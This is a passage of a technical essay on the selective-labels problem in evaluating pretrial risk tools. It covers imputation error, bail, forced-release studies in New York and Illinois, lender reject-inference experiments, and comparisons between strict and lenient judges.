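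Imputation gives the right answer whenever its assumption is true, but lenders and courts are in nearly opposite positions when it comes to justifying that assumption. If a bank strictly follows its scoring formula and rejects everybody below a cut-off, its decisions depend only on recorded facts, so the missing outcomes are missing at random in the strictest sense. But nobody below the cut-off got a loan, so there are no accepted applicants to match with the rejected ones, and a model can only extrapolate.

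Judges release many defendants who can be matched with detained ones. In New York, they released nearly half of even the riskiest 1%, so the records contain outcomes at almost every level of predicted risk. But the records don't show why judges released one defendant in that group and detained another with the same score.

Hand and Henley's remaining class of methods uses information from outside the lender's records of accepted loans. A bank can collect some by lending to a few applicants it would normally refuse and seeing who repays. A court can get the equivalent only when defendants its judges would have detained are released.

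## Why detained and released defendants with the same score differ

Same-score imputation is inaccurate when detained defendants would have behaved differently from released defendants with the same score. Several ordinary features of a courthouse make the two groups differ, some making the imputed rate too low and others too high.

### The size of the error

Take all the defendants who have one particular score. Let r be the share whom judges release, p1 the misconduct rate of the released people, and p0 the rate that the detained people would have had if released. The true rate for everyone with that score is

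r × p1 + (1 − r) × p0

Same-score imputation replaces p0 with p1, so its answer for the whole group is p1. The imputed rate minus the true rate is therefore

p1 − [r × p1 + (1 − r) × p0] = (1 − r) × (p1 − p0)

A negative result means that imputation understates the risk. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) rearrange the same relation so that the true rate equals the released rate plus the detained share times p0 − p1, the gap between the detained and released rates. This gap can differ for every combination of recorded facts, but imputation sets it to zero for all of them.

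The error is small if the gap is small or if judges detain few people. Suppose that in every band of the invented court, the detained people's rate would have been 20 percentage points higher than the released people's. The imputed rate would then be 2 points too low in the low band, where judges detained 10% of defendants, 6 points too low in the medium band, and 12 points too low in the high band, which is the only band the tool flags.

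New York City judges released 73.6% of defendants overall but only 48.5% of the riskiest 1%. A 20-point gap in outcome rates between detained and released defendants with the same score would shift the overall rate by about 5 points and the riskiest group's rate by about 10.

Court records supply r and p1 but never p0. To guess the sign of the error, an evaluator has to consider why some defendants are detained while others with the same score are released.

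### What the judge sees and the dataset lacks

Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with gang tattoos. Suppose that judges can see whether a young defendant has one, that such tattoos strongly predict misconduct, and that judges never release anyone who has one, but the dataset has no record of tattoos. The released group then includes only young people without tattoos, and imputation assigns their low misconduct rate to all young defendants. A tool that recommended releasing all young people would look much safer than it was.

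In the invented court, suppose 48 of the 120 detained people in the high band have such tattoos and a 90% chance of misconduct, while everyone else in the band has a 40% chance. The detained group's rate is then

(48 × 90% + 72 × 40%) / 120 = 60%

The released group's rate is still 40%, so the imputed rate for the band is 12 points too low.

Most of the unrecorded information is mundane. Kleinberg and colleagues' New York data list only the most serious charge against each defendant, but the judge knows all of them. The judge also sees how defendants behave and what they are wearing, usually the clothes they were arrested in. New York judges also received a release recommendation based partly on whether the defendant had a phone, a local address and someone expected to come to court. Steging and Zbiegień note that judges typically have bail reports containing much more information than the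 Pennsylvania dataset in their study.

If judges correctly interpret information that the score omits, the defendants they detain are riskier than released defendants with the same score, and imputation understates their risk. If judges react to something irrelevant, such as a scowl, the two groups are equally risky. Comparisons between strict and lenient judges offer some evidence of which case is closer to the truth.

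The gap can also be negative, because judges may worry about something other than the outcome in the data. Steging and Zbiegień's models predict failure to appear, but judges also consider public safety. A judge might detain a man for fear that he will attack his former partner, even though he would attend every hearing. If judges detain many people like him, detained defendants could, if released, miss hearings at a lower rate than released defendants with the same score.

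### Facts that the score omits or rounds away

Some differences between detained and released defendants appear in the records but are not captured by the score. In the invented court, one such difference was whether the defendant was on probation. Matching on probation raised the imputed rate for detained people in the high band from 40% to about 57%. Because 60% of the band was detained, the error formula translates that 17-point increase into a rise of about 10 points in the band's overall rate.

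Rounding has a similar effect. On the Public Safety Assessment, for example, people with different point totals can share a score, but a judge who reads the criminal record can still tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues found that New York's judges released over 90% of the defendants with the lowest predicted risk and smaller shares as predicted risk rose. Detained people will therefore tend to be nearer the top of a wide score band, so the rate imputed to them is usually too low.

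An evaluator can remove this part of the error by matching on more recorded facts, though that may not change much. Steging and Zbiegień trained models on released defendants alone, then again after reweighting those defendants to resemble the whole population. The two sets of predictions were almost the same. This might mean that detained and released defendants in Pennsylvania differed little in recorded ways. But the models were weak, scoring about 11 on released defendants on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, so the records may have contained too little information for reweighting to matter. In either case, the result gives no evidence about unrecorded facts.

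### Bail that nobody pays

When a judge sets money bail, release also depends on whether the defendant or their family can raise the money. Rambachan and colleagues describe a similar two-step process in lending, where a researcher may have a good model of which applicants a bank approves but little idea why some approved applicants decline the loan.

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a judge who sets bail is predicting both misconduct and what the defendant can afford. Judges set more than trivial amounts even for defendants who seem safe, because a defendant with money at stake has a reason to return to court. A judge who overestimates what a defendant can afford can therefore keep someone in jail they meant to release.

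Steging and Zbiegień cite an estimate that people who cannot pay bail make up about a third of US pretrial detainees. They treat these defendants' outcomes as missing, although they acknowledge the argument that the judge technically granted bail.

People jailed because they cannot pay bail may be riskier than people who paid, since bail amounts and poverty are probably both related to misconduct to some degree. Judges may ask for more money from people they consider riskier, and people who cannot raise bail may also lack a car or a stable address, which makes hearings easier to miss. Without these links, people jailed for lack of money would be no riskier than those who paid, so they would pull p0 toward p1 and shrink the error.

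Bail could also leave the detained group with a lower risk of misconduct than the released group. Suppose a court sets bail according to the seriousness of the charge. People accused of serious offences then stay in jail because they can't pay, while people with long records of petty theft go home. If the people with theft records are more likely to be arrested again, the released group has the higher misconduct rate, and imputing that rate to the detained group overstates its risk.

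### Conditions of release and time at risk

So far the would-be outcome has meant what a defendant would do "if released", without specifying the conditions of release. Released defendants may have to report to a supervisor or wear an electronic monitor, or they may have money at stake. Their recorded misconduct rate is the rate under those conditions.

If the court would release its detained defendants under the same conditions, this does no harm. But if the question is what defendants would do without conditions, the released group's own rate is also too low. Let q1 be the rate that released people would have had without conditions. The imputed rate minus the true rate becomes

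r × (p1 − q1) + (1 − r) × (p1 − p0)

Suppose that release conditions reduced the rate among released people in the invented high band from 50% to the recorded 40%, and that the detained people would have had a rate of 60% without conditions. The band's true rate without conditions is then 56%, so the imputed rate of 40% is 16 points too low. The conditions on released people account for 4 of those points.

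Conditions can also distort the score itself. Kleinberg and colleagues mention an example from a 2007 paper by Bushway and Smith, in which judges send all young offenders to a programme that greatly reduces their risk. Young people in the data would then look no riskier than older ones, and a tool built from the data would give age little weight. Its scores for young defendants would be right only as long as the programme continued.

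Short jail stays also lower the recorded rate of misconduct among released defendants, because some of them raise bail only after several weeks and so have less time free before their cases end. For example, if a person has a 2% chance of misconduct in each week of freedom and the case lasts 26 weeks, the chance of any misconduct is 1 − 0.98^26, or about 41%, with immediate release. If the person spends the first six weeks in jail, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%.

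Imputation assigns the lower misconduct rate of defendants released partway through their cases to detained defendants who, if released at the first hearing, would have been free for the whole case. An evaluator can reduce this error by counting misconduct per week free, if the records include the dates on which people left jail.

### Two courts with the same records

These causes work in opposite directions, so the detained defendants in the invented court could be either riskier or safer than their scores suggest. In one version, judges notice things like tattoos, and the detained people would have had misconduct rates of 10%, 30% and 60% in the low, medium and high bands if released. In the other, bail depends mostly on the charge, and the rates would have been 10%, 10% and 25%. The released people and their outcomes are the same in both versions.

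| Invented court | Same-score imputation | Riskier detainees | Safer detainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be misconduct among the 260 detained | 71 | 104 | 44 |
| Would-be misconduct in the whole court | 190 | 223 | 163 |
| Misconduct rate in the high band | 40% | 52% | 31% |
| True positive rate | 42.1% | 46.6% | 38.0% |
| False positive rate | 14.8% | 12.4% | 16.5% |
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

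The middle column's error rates come from putting 72 would-be offenders among the detained people in the high band and 32 in the other two bands:

true positive rate = (32 + 72) / (119 + 72 + 32) = 104 / 223 = 46.6%

false positive rate = (168 − 72) / (881 − 72 − 32) = 96 / 777 = 12.4%

For the last column the numbers are 30 and 14, which give 62 / 163 and 138 / 837.

When detainees are riskier than released defendants with the same score, the tool is better at telling people apart, because it had flagged many of the detainees, but its predictions are less accurate. A predicted rate of 40% for the high band would be 12 points too low with riskier detainees and 9 points too high with safer ones. In the court with riskier detainees, imputation makes the tool's error rates look worse than they are, so it does not always make the tool look better.

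The choice between the two versions also matters for policy. Detaining only the high band would release 140 people whom the judges had jailed and free 60 jail beds overall. If the detainees are riskier, 32 of the 140 would commit misconduct. The plan would prevent the same number of cases by jailing high-band people whom the judges had released, so total misconduct would stay at 119 cases. If the detainees are safer, only 14 of the 140 would commit misconduct, and the total would drop to 101.

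This court's records would be identical in both versions, so no analysis of them could determine which is true. Liu and colleagues make the general point that identifying what a detained person would have done requires assumptions beyond the data.

### Defendants whom judges almost never release

As r falls toward zero, the imputation error approaches the whole gap between p1 and p0, and p1 depends on only a handful of people. When r is zero, there are no released defendants to impute outcomes from. Rambachan and colleagues assume this does not happen, but bail law can make that assumption false. In New Hampshire, for example, some defendants are ineligible for release because of their charge.

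In 2018, De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed treating nearly unanimous decisions as if they were outcomes. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), this assumes that consistent rejection implies a negative outcome, which for bail means misconduct.

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller version of the method. The researchers train a model to predict the experts' decisions and select the cases where it gives one decision a probability of at least, say, 95%. They then check that each prediction doesn't depend on one or two people. For example, if a hotline worker on the night shift handles a type of call that colleagues never see, that worker's habits would look like a consensus. To detect this, the researchers estimate how much each prediction would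 change if one expert's past decisions counted for slightly more. The training label is the experts' decision where many of them seem to agree, and the recorded outcome everywhere else.

Learning from decisions on which judges agree has an advantage over imputation. If judges detain nearly everyone with a certain set of recorded facts, their decisions in those cases can't depend much on tattoos or other unrecorded facts. But judges can agree and still be wrong, and De-Arteaga and colleagues say that data on human decisions can't separate correct shared beliefs from mistaken ones without further assumptions. If the judges share a bias or follow an exclusionary policy, the algorithm learns it.

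Biased decisions become labels only when they are nearly universal. If judges detained 80% of one group and 50% of an otherwise identical group, neither would reach the 95% threshold, and the method would not use either group's decisions as labels. If they detained 96% of the first group, every detained member of that group could be labeled in the training data as someone who would commit misconduct. The researchers suggest comparing how often the model predicts each decision for different demographic groups, but a difference would only hint at bias, and finding none would not rule it out.

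This method is awkward to apply to bail. The 2018 paper's example of judicial consistency is defendants who are ineligible for bail. Judges all detain these defendants because the law requires it, so their agreement does not reflect expertise about risk. Suppose the invented court had to detain 20 people because of their charge, and 6 of them (30%) would have committed misconduct if released. The method would label all 20 as people who would have committed misconduct.

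Steging and Zbiegień tested a cruder rule that labels every detained defendant as a failure to appear, whether or not judges agreed. They warn that this can become self-fulfilling. A tool trained on such labels gives high scores to the kinds of people judges detain. If judges follow the scores, they detain more of these people, and the next round of training counts those detentions as further failures. Detained defendants have little hope of contesting the label, since they cannot prove that they would have come to court.

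### An argument that released defendants' rates are good enough

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, accepts that detained defendants may be riskier but argues that the difference is too small to matter for predictions of violence. The paper mainly criticizes the "high risk for violence" flag, which it claims is usually wrong because only around 2% to 5% of defendants in most places are rearrested for a violent offense before trial.

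The argument depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. If a share π of defendants would be rearrested for violence, then for a flag to be correct at least a share α of the time, the tool needs a likelihood ratio of at least

[α / (1 − α)] × [(1 − π) / π]

With π at 3% and α at 50%, the required ratio is 0.97 / 0.03, or about 32. Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios between 2 and 6. In data from Broward County, Florida, the commercial tool COMPAS flagged 39.6% of the people who were later arrested for violence and 9.2% of those who were not, a ratio of 4.3. At a 3% rate of violence, about 12% of the people flagged by such a tool would be arrested for violence.

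The 3% rate comes from released defendants. If the detained people were more dangerous, the true rate would be higher and the required ratio lower. Pollanen calls this the strongest objection to the analysis and offers three replies.

A judge needs to know the chance of violence if a defendant whose case is still undecided goes free. Released defendants' rates also measure violence after release, but only among people whom a judge has already decided to let go. De-Arteaga and colleagues made the same point in 2018, noting that a model trained on released defendants estimates the chance of misconduct given both the recorded facts and a judge's decision to release, not given the recorded facts alone.

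Pollanen then grants that released defendants are plausibly safer than the rest, but wrongly says that this makes the analysis "more conservative". The paper argues that tools fall short of the required ratio, and using a rate that is too low makes that ratio too high, so the shortfall looks bigger than it is.

Pollanen also replies that detention has a modest effect on crime, citing a 2018 study by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang. The study used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges and found that releasing "marginal" defendants raised violent crime by about 0.5 percentage points. A paper on pretrial detention in *BPEA Conference Drafts, March 25, 2021* describes marginal defendants as those on whom judges disagree. The estimate therefore leaves out defendants whom every judge would detain, who are likely to be the most dangerous.

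Suppose that judges would disagree about 40 of the 120 people detained in the invented high band and would all detain the other 80. If released, the 40 would have a 40% misconduct rate and the 80 would have a 70% rate. Comparing judges would show that the 40 marginal detainees had the same misconduct rate as the released people. Yet the rate for all 120 would be (16 + 56) / 120, or 60%, the same as in the court with riskier detainees. Evidence about the other 80 would have to come from releases that judges did not choose.

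Pollanen's robustness check is more convincing. Doubling the rate of violence from 3% to 6% lowers the required ratio only to about 16, still far above 6. The check is also generous. By the error formula, if judges release 73.6% of defendants, as in New York, and 3% of the released are rearrested for violence, the overall rate reaches 6% only if about 14% of the detained would have been. For a tool with a ratio of 6 to be right half the time, the overall rate would have to be one in seven, which would require a rate of about 46% among the detained, 15 times the rate among the released. Including detained people in the test might change the ratio of 6, but it would have to rise a great deal for the flag to be right half the time.

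Critics of the tools can still argue that if detained defendants are vastly more dangerous than released ones, judges are already good at spotting danger and don't need an algorithm. They can also argue that there is no reason to trust an algorithm on detained defendants if it cannot predict better than judges for released ones, whose outcomes are known.

Judges can detain many high-risk people and still release others whom a tool would flag. Kleinberg and colleagues found signs of both in New York. Judges released fewer people as predicted risk rose, but more than half of the people they released from the riskiest 1% later missed court. The judges had either missed or tolerated the risk that the algorithm identified in these defendants.

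Those figures concern missed hearings, which are far more common than violence. Among the same released high-risk defendants, 6.1% were rearrested for a violent crime, compared with 3.7% of all released defendants. Flagging that group for violence would have been wrong about 94% of the time, which supports Pollanen's main claim. The test is somewhat unfair, because the algorithm was trained to predict missed hearings. When Kleinberg and colleagues trained it to predict murder, rape and robbery instead, rearrests for those crimes fell by 57.3% in their simulation without detaining more people, though that figure relies on imputed outcomes for the people newly released. A ranking can therefore be useful even when most people at the top would not commit a violent crime.

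Pollanen's conclusion about rare violence holds despite the objection because tools fall so far short of the required ratio. For a common outcome such as rearrest of any kind, which Pollanen puts at 20% to 30%, a flag that is right half the time needs a ratio of only 2.3 to 4, and a modest change in the detained defendants' rate can determine whether a tool reaches it. In the invented court, which counts all misconduct, 22.3% of defendants would commit misconduct if the detainees are riskier. The tool then has a ratio of 3.8 and needs 3.5, so its flag is right 52% of the time. If the detainees are safer, the overall rate is 16.3%, the tool has a ratio of 2.3 and needs 5.1, and its flag is right 31% of the time.

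## What happened when people who would have been detained were released

Sometimes a court ruling, a new law or a deliberate experiment frees people who would otherwise have been detained, and their outcomes are recorded. To test same-score imputation, an evaluator must compare those outcomes with the outcomes of people who had the same scores and would have been released anyway. Few studies of forced releases allow that comparison.

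### How a forced release fills the gap

Suppose a new law makes the invented court release everybody, and next year's 1,000 defendants resemble this year's. Judges used to release 40% of the high band, and 40% of those released committed misconduct. Now the whole band is free and 52% of it commits misconduct. The error formula, solved for p0, gives the rate among the people whom judges would have detained:

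p0 = (rate for the whole band − r × p1) / (1 − r) = (52% − 0.4 × 40%) / 0.6 = 60%

The evaluator needs the release rate and the misconduct rate at each score before the law, and the misconduct rate at each score after it, but doesn't need to identify the defendants who would have been detained without the law.

The calculation also assumes that nothing else changed, and small changes can do a lot of damage. Suppose police start making more arrests, which adds 4 points to everyone's misconduct rate, and the low band's detainees were never any riskier than its released defendants. The low band's rate rises from 10% to 14%. The formula attributes the whole rise to the tenth of the band that judges used to detain:

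(14% − 0.9 × 10%) / 0.1 = 50%

People with a true rate of 14% appear to have a rate of 50%. This distortion is larger when judges detain fewer people.

A rise in total misconduct also doesn't show that detainees are riskier than released people with the same scores. Even if all 260 detainees behaved like those released people, freeing them would raise the court's total from 119 cases to 190, because they could not commit this kind of misconduct in jail.

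### The Baxstrom patients

Johnnie Baxstrom's prison sentence in New York ended in 1961, but the state kept him in a secure hospital for mentally ill prisoners. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the US Supreme Court ruled that the procedure for holding him violated his right to equal protection. The state then had to move nearly 1,000 patients from two secure hospitals to ordinary mental hospitals.

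*The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972) reports that four years later, about half of the patients were still in ordinary mental hospitals, 27% were living in the community, 14% had died, and only 3% were in a prison or a secure hospital. Steadman (1973) found no significant differences between the 26 patients who went back to secure hospitals and the rest, though those who returned tended to be younger and to have more serious criminal records.

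State researchers also followed a sample of 98 patients who had reached the community. Fourteen of them were violent toward another person. Seven were arrested for it and the other seven went back to hospital, so arrest records alone would have missed half of the violent patients.

The researchers scored these patients on juvenile record, earlier arrests, violent convictions and the seriousness of the original offence. Of the 36 patients who were under 50 and scored at least 5 out of 15, 11 were violent (31%). Of the other 62, three were violent (5%). Detaining the 36 would have stopped most of the violence but also confined 25 people who harmed nobody. These figures probably overstate the score's accuracy, since the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the outcomes.

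The ruling moved patients to other hospitals, which then decided whom to release. The 98 released patients are therefore a selected group too, presumably safer than those who stayed. The study also had no comparison group of people with the same scores who had never been in a secure hospital, so it can't show whether the patients did worse than their scores implied. The patients were also middle-aged and had spent an average of 14 years in institutions, which makes them very different from people who have just been arrested.

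### New York's 2020 bail law

In January 2020, New York State abolished bail and pretrial detention for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies. Most evaluations of the change come from the Data Collaborative for Justice, a research centre at John Jay College of Criminal Justice.

In *Does New York's Bail Reform Law Impact Recidivism?*, Ropac and Rempel (2023) compared people in New York City whom the law required judges to release in the first half of 2020 with people facing similar charges for whom judges had set bail or ordered detention in the first half of 2019. They weighted the groups to match on more than 60 recorded characteristics. Within two years, 44% of the 2020 group had a new arrest that led to prosecution, compared with 50% of the 2019 group.

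This comparison measures how jailing people affects their likelihood of offending over the following two years. The selective labels problem instead concerns whether the people judges detain are riskier than people with the same records whom judges release. The 2020 group includes both kinds of people, because the law freed everyone with these charges, including many who would have been released anyway.

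That mixture can make release look better than it is. In the invented court with riskier detainees, all 200 high-band defendants would be released under the new law, and 52% would commit misconduct. A study matching on score would compare them with the 120 people detained the year before, whose rate would have been 60%. Even if jail had no effect on later behaviour, the released group's misconduct rate would be 8 points lower. Ropac and Rempel acknowledge that unrecorded differences could bias their results. Their records of earlier cases went back only two years, while judges could see a defendant's whole history.

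The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Testing the Long-Term Impact of Bail Reform Across New York State* later used the same matched design to study the whole state over 50 months, under the amended version of the law that took effect in July 2020. It reports re-arrest rates in New York City of 57% for people released under the law and 66% for the comparison group. It found no effect in the rest of the state. The longer follow-up does not remove the mixing problem.

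The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Examining the System-Wide Effect of Eliminating Bail in New York City* avoided the problem by tracking re-arrest for whole categories of charges before and after the law, and comparing charges that were no longer eligible for bail with charges that still were. Overall re-arrest did not change. The matched studies may have made release look better than it was. Alternatively, because judges had already been releasing many people with the affected charges, the effect on those newly freed may have been too diluted to detect.

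In the matched study of New York City, released defendants who already had another case pending were re-arrested more often within two years than the comparison group (69% against 63%). Among defendants with no pending case, the released group was re-arrested less often (39% against 48%). If judges do spot risk that isn't in the records, this would bias the comparison in favour of release, so it can't explain why released defendants with a pending case did worse.

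### Re-arrest before the case ended

*Examining the Impact of Eliminating Bail on Recidivism* (Koppel and Ropac, 2025) measures the outcome closest to what a risk tool predicts. For cases in New York City's suburbs and upstate New York, it counts re-arrests within six months of the first court hearing, or before the case ended if that came sooner.

| Re-arrested before the case ended | Before the law | After the law | Change (points) |
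|---|---|---|---|
| Pending case, charge lost bail | 25.9% | 40.1% | +14.2 |
| Pending case, charge kept bail | 27.7% | 33.4% | +5.7 |
| No pending case or conviction, charge lost bail | 7.9% | 8.6% | +0.7 |
| No pending case or conviction, charge kept bail | 12.4% | 11.2% | −1.2 |

After adjusting for defendants' characteristics, the county and the month, Koppel and Ropac estimate that abolishing bail raised the re-arrest rate by 6.6 percentage points among people with a pending case. For all defendants, the estimated increase was 1.8 points, well within the margin of error. Over two years, the increase for the pending-case group disappeared.

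The re-arrest rates from before the law include people who were in jail for some or all of the period, where they could hardly be re-arrested. Koppel and Ropac deliberately did not adjust for this, because they wanted to measure the law's total effect. Re-arrest would therefore have risen even if the newly released were no riskier than anyone else with a pending case, so the rise does not show that judges had been detaining the right people.

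A rough calculation shows how little we can learn from the 6.6 points. If everyone in the pending-case group had been either free or jailed for the whole period before the law, and 10% had been jailed, all the re-arrests would have come from the other 90%, whose own rate would have been 25.9 / 0.9, or about 29%. The newly released 10% would then have added the 6.6 points, which means a re-arrest rate of 66%, more than twice that of the others.

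If 40% had been jailed, the same arithmetic gives re-arrest rates of 43% for the people who were already free and 16.5% for the newly released. The two rates are equal when about a fifth had been jailed. Judges had set bail or ordered detention for 53.9% of this group in 2019, but some of those people paid, and others probably left jail within days or weeks. The re-arrest rates don't show what share had been jailed, so they can't settle which group was riskier. A breakdown by score, with the time each person spent in jail, would come much closer to settling it.

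### What else changed in 2020

The rise of 5.7 points among people whose charges still allowed bail shows that simple before-and-after comparisons can mislead. Treating the whole 14.2-point rise for charges that no longer allowed bail as the law's effect would more than double the estimate.

Much of the background change probably came from the pandemic. Ropac and Rempel report that arrests fell steeply from mid-March to May 2020, that police solved fewer crimes, and that prosecutors declined more cases. All of this lowers recorded re-arrest. Court backlogs also made cases last longer, which gave released defendants more time to be re-arrested. But Koppel and Ropac found significant increases for the pending-case group in January and February, before the pandemic, so the lockdowns can't explain all of the rise.

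Comparing charges that no longer allowed bail with charges that still did removes the effect of changes that affected both groups equally, but the law also changed how judges handled the second group. It made supervision available in every case and required judges to choose the least restrictive conditions that would bring a defendant back to court. As a result, some people whose charges still allowed bail were released who would previously have been detained. If that raised their re-arrest rate, the comparison understates the effect of release.

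The law also determined which defendants were newly released. In Ropac and Rempel's matched sample, 72% of the people released under the law faced misdemeanor charges. In the 2019 comparison group, 83.1% had not made bail, and judges had ordered 1.6% held without bail. The evidence is therefore mostly about people jailed because they could not pay bail. Nearly all violent felonies stayed eligible for bail, and the law's effects provide little evidence about defendants whom every judge would detain.

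### Illinois

Illinois went further in September 2023, when its Pretrial Fairness Act abolished money bail. Judges can still detain a defendant, but prosecutors must first prove by clear and convincing evidence that the person is dangerous or likely to flee, and that no conditions of release would be enough to address that risk.

Olson, Stemen and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA*, counted people in custody and under supervision. In the PFA's first year, average jail populations fell by 14% in urban counties and 25% in rural ones. By July 2025 they had risen again, and in Cook County, which includes Chicago, more people were in jail awaiting trial than before the law. The total number of people in jail or under supervision before trial had risen by 17% statewide.

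These totals count people and don't include misconduct rates, so they can't show how the newly released behaved. Even with those rates, it would be hard to tell. The number of supervised defendants in rural counties grew by 138%, which Olson and colleagues attribute mainly to a new state office that began offering supervision in places that had none, so a fall in missed hearings could be due to supervision. Judges also still detain the defendants they consider most dangerous, so those people's outcomes are still missing.

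### Lenders who accepted everyone

Lenders can deliberately accept applicants they would normally reject and observe how many default. *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) describes a British lender that occasionally accepted almost every applicant and absorbed the losses, so that it would not need reject inference (estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid). The lender also recorded whom it would normally have accepted. They made up about two-thirds of applicants, and nearly 30% of them defaulted. Of all 12,208 applicants, 34.6% defaulted, which implies a rate of about 44% among those the lender would normally have rejected.

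In an earlier paper on the same data, *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, Crook and Banasik (2002) built a model from only the normally accepted applicants. It classified 76.2% correctly when tested on other accepted applicants, but 70.8% when tested on all applicants. A model trained on all applicants reached only 72.2%, so the missing outcomes distorted the measured accuracy much more than they reduced the model's actual accuracy. The gap between the two tests grew as the lender became stricter. In a simulation where the lender accepted only the safest fifth, the model scored 89.3% on accepted applicants and 70.2% on all applicants.

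Reweighting the accepted applicants hardly helped, and with a strict cut-off it made the model worse. Using a model of the accepted applicants to fill in outcomes for the rejected ones made almost no difference.

A second lender, which made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applicants at random. According to *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), 66% of them defaulted, meaning they fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the applicants the lender had accepted in the normal way. The main file contains 39,579 accepted and 18,047 rejected applications. This can't be the lender's usual mix, because if the random sample had come from it, 125% of the rejected applicants would have had to default to produce an average of 66%. The paper puts the usual acceptance rate at 20% to 40%, which implies that between 73% and 84% of rejected applicants would have defaulted.

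Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) tested models on the same data in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*. A model trained on accepted applicants had an AUC of 0.73 among accepted applicants and 0.80 in the random sample, so the usual test understated how well it ranked people. But among the 30% it rated safest, 84% of accepted applicants repaid, compared with 79% of the random sample. The invented court with riskier detainees has the same combination of better ranking and underestimated risk.

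They also compared 28 versions of a model. The versions' ranking on accepted applicants had a correlation of about zero with their ranking on the random sample, so a lender picking the best version from its own records would have done about as well choosing at random.

In one experiment, they labelled every rejected applicant a defaulter, much as Steging and Zbiegień's crudest rule labels every detained defendant as a failure to appear. The AUC in the random sample fell from 0.80 to 0.68, although most of those labels were probably right. Among accepted applicants, the model looked slightly better than before.

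The strongest evidence for imputation comes from the same lender. *Fighting Sampling Bias* estimated the default rate among the applicants a new model would accept. Estimates based on accepted applicants alone were typically off by 3.6 percentage points. Assigning rejected applicants random outcomes drawn from an existing model's predictions, and averaging over many draws, cut the error to 1.3 points. A doubly robust estimate was off by 11.7 points, which the paper attributes partly to the difficulty of predicting outcomes from 2,409 recorded facts.

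Conditions here favoured imputation because the lender's approvals were fully automated and so depended on recorded facts. In a simulation, the researchers replaced some of the automatic decisions with ones based on a fact hidden from the model, roughly as a judge does when reacting to something in the courtroom. Imputation became less accurate, but it was still more accurate than testing on accepted applicants alone.

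*A case study of reject inference* (Gayler, 2017) compared accepted and rejected applicants with the same score, which none of the results above do. It used credit-bureau records, which show how people rejected by one lender repaid their debts elsewhere. The relationship between score and repayment differed strongly between the two groups, so extrapolating from the accepted applicants would have been badly misleading. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) also followed rejected applicants through their other loans and found that they defaulted more often than approved ones, but it did not compare applicants with the same score. Courts have no equivalent records, because a defendant jailed by one court is not free anywhere else.

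## Comparing strict and lenient judges

When a judge detains a defendant, no one can observe what that defendant would have done if released, but a more lenient judge may have released a very similar defendant. Judges in the same courthouse differ a good deal in how many people they release. If courts assign cases to judges at random, the lenient judges' records show what happens when defendants like those the strict judges detain are released.

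In New York City, the assignment of judges to defendants is close to random. According to *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022), a supervising judge in each county courthouse schedules the day and night shifts. Defendants come to court soon after their arrest, so police, lawyers and defendants can hardly predict which judge they will get. Judges can ask for particular shifts, so a fair comparison has to stay within the same courtroom, shift, weekday and month. In such comparisons, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found little relation between a defendant's recorded characteristics and the judge's leniency.

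### Contraction with two judges

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a method called contraction when they named the selective labels problem. It takes the people a lenient judge released and simulates detaining more of them, starting with those who have the highest risk scores. For example, two hypothetical judges each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 150 commit misconduct, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 130 do.

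These totals don't show which judge is better at spotting risk, because anyone who detains more people will prevent some misconduct. So the evaluator lowers the lenient judge's release rate to match the strict judge's by ranking the 900 released people by the tool's score and removing the 100 with the highest scores. All 100 were free, so their outcomes are known, and 45 of them committed misconduct.

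| Invented pair of judges | Cases | Released | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 1,000 | 900 | 150 |
| Lenient judge's releases, minus the 100 highest scores | 1,000 | 800 | 105 |
| Strict judge | 1,000 | 800 | 130 |

Detaining by score leaves 25 fewer cases of misconduct (19%) than the strict judge's choices, with the same number of people released. Detaining 100 of the 900 defendants the lenient judge released at random would have removed about 17 cases and left 133, so the strict judge did barely better than random selection.

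We can also hold misconduct equal and compare the number of people released. Suppose 20 of the 40 highest scorers committed misconduct. Removing only those 40 people leaves 130 cases, the same number as under the strict judge, but 860 people are free instead of 800.

The method is attractive because nobody has to guess an outcome. But it assumes that the two judges see similar defendants. If the strict judge worked Saturday nights and drew riskier people, the 130 would reflect their higher risk as well as the judge's decisions. The method also assumes that judges affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining people. A judge who attached stricter supervision to every release could lower the misconduct rate without being any better at choosing whom to release.

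Contraction also needs many cases. With 1,000 cases per judge, the tool's advantage of 25 over the strict judge has a margin of error of about 28 either way, so it could be due to chance. With 10,000 per judge, the advantage would be 250 and the margin about 89.

More cases would not remove the other limits. The lenient judge releases 90% of defendants, so contraction can't evaluate any policy that releases more than that. It also can't test releasing anyone the lenient judge held, even if the tool gives some of those 100 people very low scores. The lenient judge's decisions and the tool's scores therefore together determine who is in the group of 800. Contraction gives a misconduct rate at a chosen release rate, but not the tool's true positive rate, which depends on what the 100 would have done if released.

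### The five leniency groups in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues sorted New York's judges into five groups by leniency. They compared judges only within the same borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, and only where at least five judges had sat, which left a little over half of their sample. From most to least lenient, the groups released 82.9%, 76.3%, 73.3%, 69.4% and 60.6% of defendants.

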